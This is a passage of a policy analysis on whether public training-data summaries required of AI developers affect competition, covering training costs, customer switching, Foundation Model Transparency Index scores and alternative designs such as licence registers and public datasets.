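A start-up that reads a laboratory's training-data summary can download the listed public datasets immediately and crawl the listed sites. It may not have permission to use everything it finds, because a site that was open when the laboratory crawled it in 2022 may since have opted out of data mining. The summary does not give the start-up any right to copy the data.

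The start-up could look for a good mix by experiment. If it divided its data into five kinds and varied their shares in steps of 10%, there would be 1,001 possible mixes. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so testing every mix at that size would take about 1.2 × 10^23. On Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed and rented at $2 an hour, this would cost roughly $135,000. The start-up can afford that, so not knowing the laboratory's rough proportions may not be much of an obstacle. However, the best mix for a small model may not suit a large one, and there are far more ways to choose individual pages than to divide up five kinds of data.

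A newcomer that copied a developer's list of data sources would still have to pay to process the data, which could be expensive. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pre-training run. IBM's spending may not be typical, since Writer, another developer, reported spending about $6 million on compute and $1.5 million on research, with no separate figure for data.

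Compute remains the biggest gap. At the same rental price, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million, more than five times the start-up's entire budget. The summary might help the start-up waste less money on poor data, but it still could not afford a training run of that size.

Meta's report on Llama 1 named the model's data sources and the proportion of training data drawn from each, which is more than the EU now requires. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, found no equivalent breakdown in Meta's later Llama reports. No study seems to have examined how much the original breakdown helped other developers.

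### Whether customers would switch

Disclosure can make customers switch only if they read it, care about it and can move to a better supplier without too much expense. Few consumers are likely to read it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Only 29% of the users, compared with 73% of the builders, had heard of or used system cards, the documents in which developers describe their systems.

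Users cared most about accuracy and privacy. All three groups also wanted much more information about training data than they thought they had, but 112 of the 400 people could not say whether their AI tool provided any. Part of the problem is how companies write. *Two-thirds of AI companies fail to clearly explain what happens* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a study of what companies tell people about their data.

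Business customers are more likely to use the information. Smith and colleagues asked builders to imagine choosing a model for a product. 77% put at least one governance feature, such as audits or training-data information, among their top three needs, compared with 56% for a low-stakes task. No single feature rose significantly, so this is only weak evidence of interest in training data. Stanford CRFM found that companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as other developers for disclosing how they built their models. Their customers may have asked for this information, or the companies may have had less to hide.

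Public bodies could also reward openness. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes a score for documentation based on the AI Act. The Swiss model Apertus 70B scored highest of 39 models, with 38 points out of 42 against an average of 26.9. A ministry that cared about documentation would have a reason to choose a small developer, provided the model was good enough for its work. But open-weight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored 31, so the advantage is not enormous.

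Switching models may be expensive even for a customer that wants to. A company that has spent a year adapting its software to one model has learned that model's weaknesses and would have to learn another's. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a developer might respond to these switching costs if the law required it to be more open.

In one economic model, an AI developer sets a price and decides how much information and how many tools to publish. A customer builds a product on the developer's AI model, and a rival AI model later becomes available. Published material makes both AI models easier to adapt, whereas the customer's experience helps only with the original one. The developer may therefore start with a low price so that the customer uses its AI model heavily, gains experience and stays with it.

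If the law requires full openness, the rival's model can become so easy to adopt that the customer will leave the established developer even if its early price is low. The developer then has no reason to keep that price low, so it raises it, and the customer invests less in its own product. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss is greater than the later benefit of an easier switch. The rival still wins the customer, so a rule can weaken an established developer and leave society worse off.

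The trap can disappear if the customer can reuse its experience with another model, and the analysis finds that the rule does no harm outside the trap. The rule it studies is also much stronger than the EU's. A customer does not need a list of scraped domains to adapt a model, so a public summary probably does little to help the customer switch or to make the developer raise its price. There appears to be no study of whether customers have switched because of a training-data summary.

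### What regulators and researchers could find

Training-data summaries would help competition agencies if they revealed something the agencies could not easily learn otherwise. Suppose ten developers published complete lists of their sources, and a large video site appeared only on the list of the company that owned it. An agency would have good reason to ask whether the owner was keeping rivals from using the site's data. If only three of the ten published complete lists, the agency could infer much less from the comparison.

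Exclusive licences would be harder to spot, because summaries don't have to name licensors. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM, of 13 developers, named its licensors voluntarily. Agencies that can demand contracts can get better evidence from them, as long as they know whom to ask. No competition case appears to have begun with a training-data summary.

Researchers have had more success in measuring secrecy. Islam and Zaman scored 41 open-weight and open-source releases on 24 questions about pre-training. They used ChatGPT for the initial coding, and both then checked every answer. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. These results can embarrass a developer into publishing more, but they do not show whether the developer has misused market power.

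### Whether the leaders have become more open

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record of what companies disclose about data. In October 2023, Stanford CRFM found that companies met on average 20% of the index's requirements on data and 17% of those on data labour, the work people do to create or label training material. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported 34% for data and 50% for data labour the following May, but only 7% for access to the data itself.

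In the December 2025 edition, apparently the latest, companies scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they acquire data and 15% for disclosing the data's properties, such as size and languages. These scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and scored a different group of companies.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all three editions, which allows a rough comparison. The two main groups of data questions contain 17 requirements in each edition. The counts below come from the published percentages and leave out some smaller groups, such as the 2025 questions on data processing.

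| Requirements met, out of 17 | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| These four together, out of 68 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Average for all companies scored | 3.2 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

Together, the four leading developers met 13 of 68 requirements each time. The identical totals are a coincidence, but there is no sign that the four became more open as a group. OpenAI met fewer requirements than before, and Google met more. Smaller developers account for much of the improvement in 2024, when companies such as AI21 Labs published new information for the index. xAI, which joined the index in 2025, met none of the 17 requirements.

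These scores are weak evidence about the effect of the EU rule, because the researchers chose the models in May 2025, before the duty to publish began. OpenAI and the others have since published summaries that might earn them a few more points. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data. A legal duty does not remove that deterrent, so companies may publish as little as they can.

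### How disclosure could protect large developers

Disclosure has a fixed cost, which weighs more heavily on small firms. If a summary cost $100,000 to prepare, it would take 5% of a start-up's $2 million revenue and 0.001% of a large rival's $10 billion. There seem to be no published measurements of the real cost, and the UK government did not estimate it. The best grades for EU summaries have gone to small, open developers, so the present template is probably not a serious obstacle, though a requirement to list individual works could be.

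Licensing could cost far more than paperwork. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite a price of $5,000 per book. At that price, 100,000 books would cost $500 million. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) puts the cost of mandatory licensing for a large model at millions if not billions of dollars. It adds that well-funded companies can afford to buy some licences and fight over the rest in court. A start-up could go bankrupt before winning such a case.

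*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, uses a formal model to compare copyright policies. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, Peukert warns that voluntary licensing alone could lead to high clearance costs and too little training data. Disclosure makes the existing duty to buy licences easier to enforce, without creating a new one. The more it helps copyright holders, the more it costs developers that have been copying without permission, and newcomers are least able to pay.

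Developers might also delay a model or keep it out of a country with strict rules. Companies have said in surveys that they expect this, but no good study has examined whether developers do it. Such decisions could increase or reduce competition. If OpenAI withheld a model from Europe, Mistral might gain customers, but European start-ups that build on OpenAI's models would lose a supplier.

Disclosure may lead developers to choose the same data sources. It would also give them less reason to look for unusual data if rivals could copy each discovery. Customers could then have more suppliers, but with models that make the same mistakes. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) uses theory and experiments to show that competition among generative models can reduce diversity and users' welfare, but it does not examine disclosure. If Open Future is right that developers already train on much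 the same web pages, disclosure cannot make their models much more alike.

### Designs that might help competition more

Lawmakers could require more detail from large developers and little or nothing from small ones, so that newcomers could learn from established companies' disclosures without paying the same compliance costs. The objection is that a photographer is no better off if the company that copied her pictures is small. A size threshold therefore makes more sense in a competition rule than in a copyright rule. Lawmakers would also have to choose between compute and revenue as the measure of size, as they did in the frontier-model laws.

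Confidential reports to a regulator could contain the facts that matter most for competition: the amount of user data, the exact mix of sources and the full licence contracts. The regulator could compare developers' reports and find archives that one developer had licensed exclusively. But the reports would help rivals only if the regulator had the staff and the will to act. It could publish totals, such as the number of large archives under exclusive licence, though with so few buyers, people might guess which developer held each licence.

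A public register of exclusive licences would give newcomers more information. It could list each archive and the date its exclusivity ends, but not the price, so a start-up would know which sellers to avoid and when to return. Companies might evade the register with contracts that are exclusive in practice but not in name, such as those that give the buyer a right to match any later offer, so the regulator would still need to read some contracts.

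Collective licensing would deal with permission as well as information. Küsters and Kullas describe Real Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Quora and Yahoo. Developers could get licences through one organisation instead of negotiating with every site, but it was uncertain whether the leading laboratories would take part. Peukert goes further and proposes a compulsory licence, with a royalty set by a public authority. A royalty of 1% of revenue would cost a start-up earning $2 million only $20,000, while a flat fee might exclude it. However, owners would lose the right to refuse, and the authority could easily set the wrong price.

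Shared public datasets would give newcomers the training data itself. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that free datasets also limit what private sellers can charge, because buyers have an alternative. Governments could pay for collections in fields where good data is scarce, such as medicine or smaller languages, and get the owners' permission once for everyone. This would be expensive, and it would not replace the conversations that large developers collect from their users. Leading developers could use the datasets too, but they would gain less if they already had similar data.
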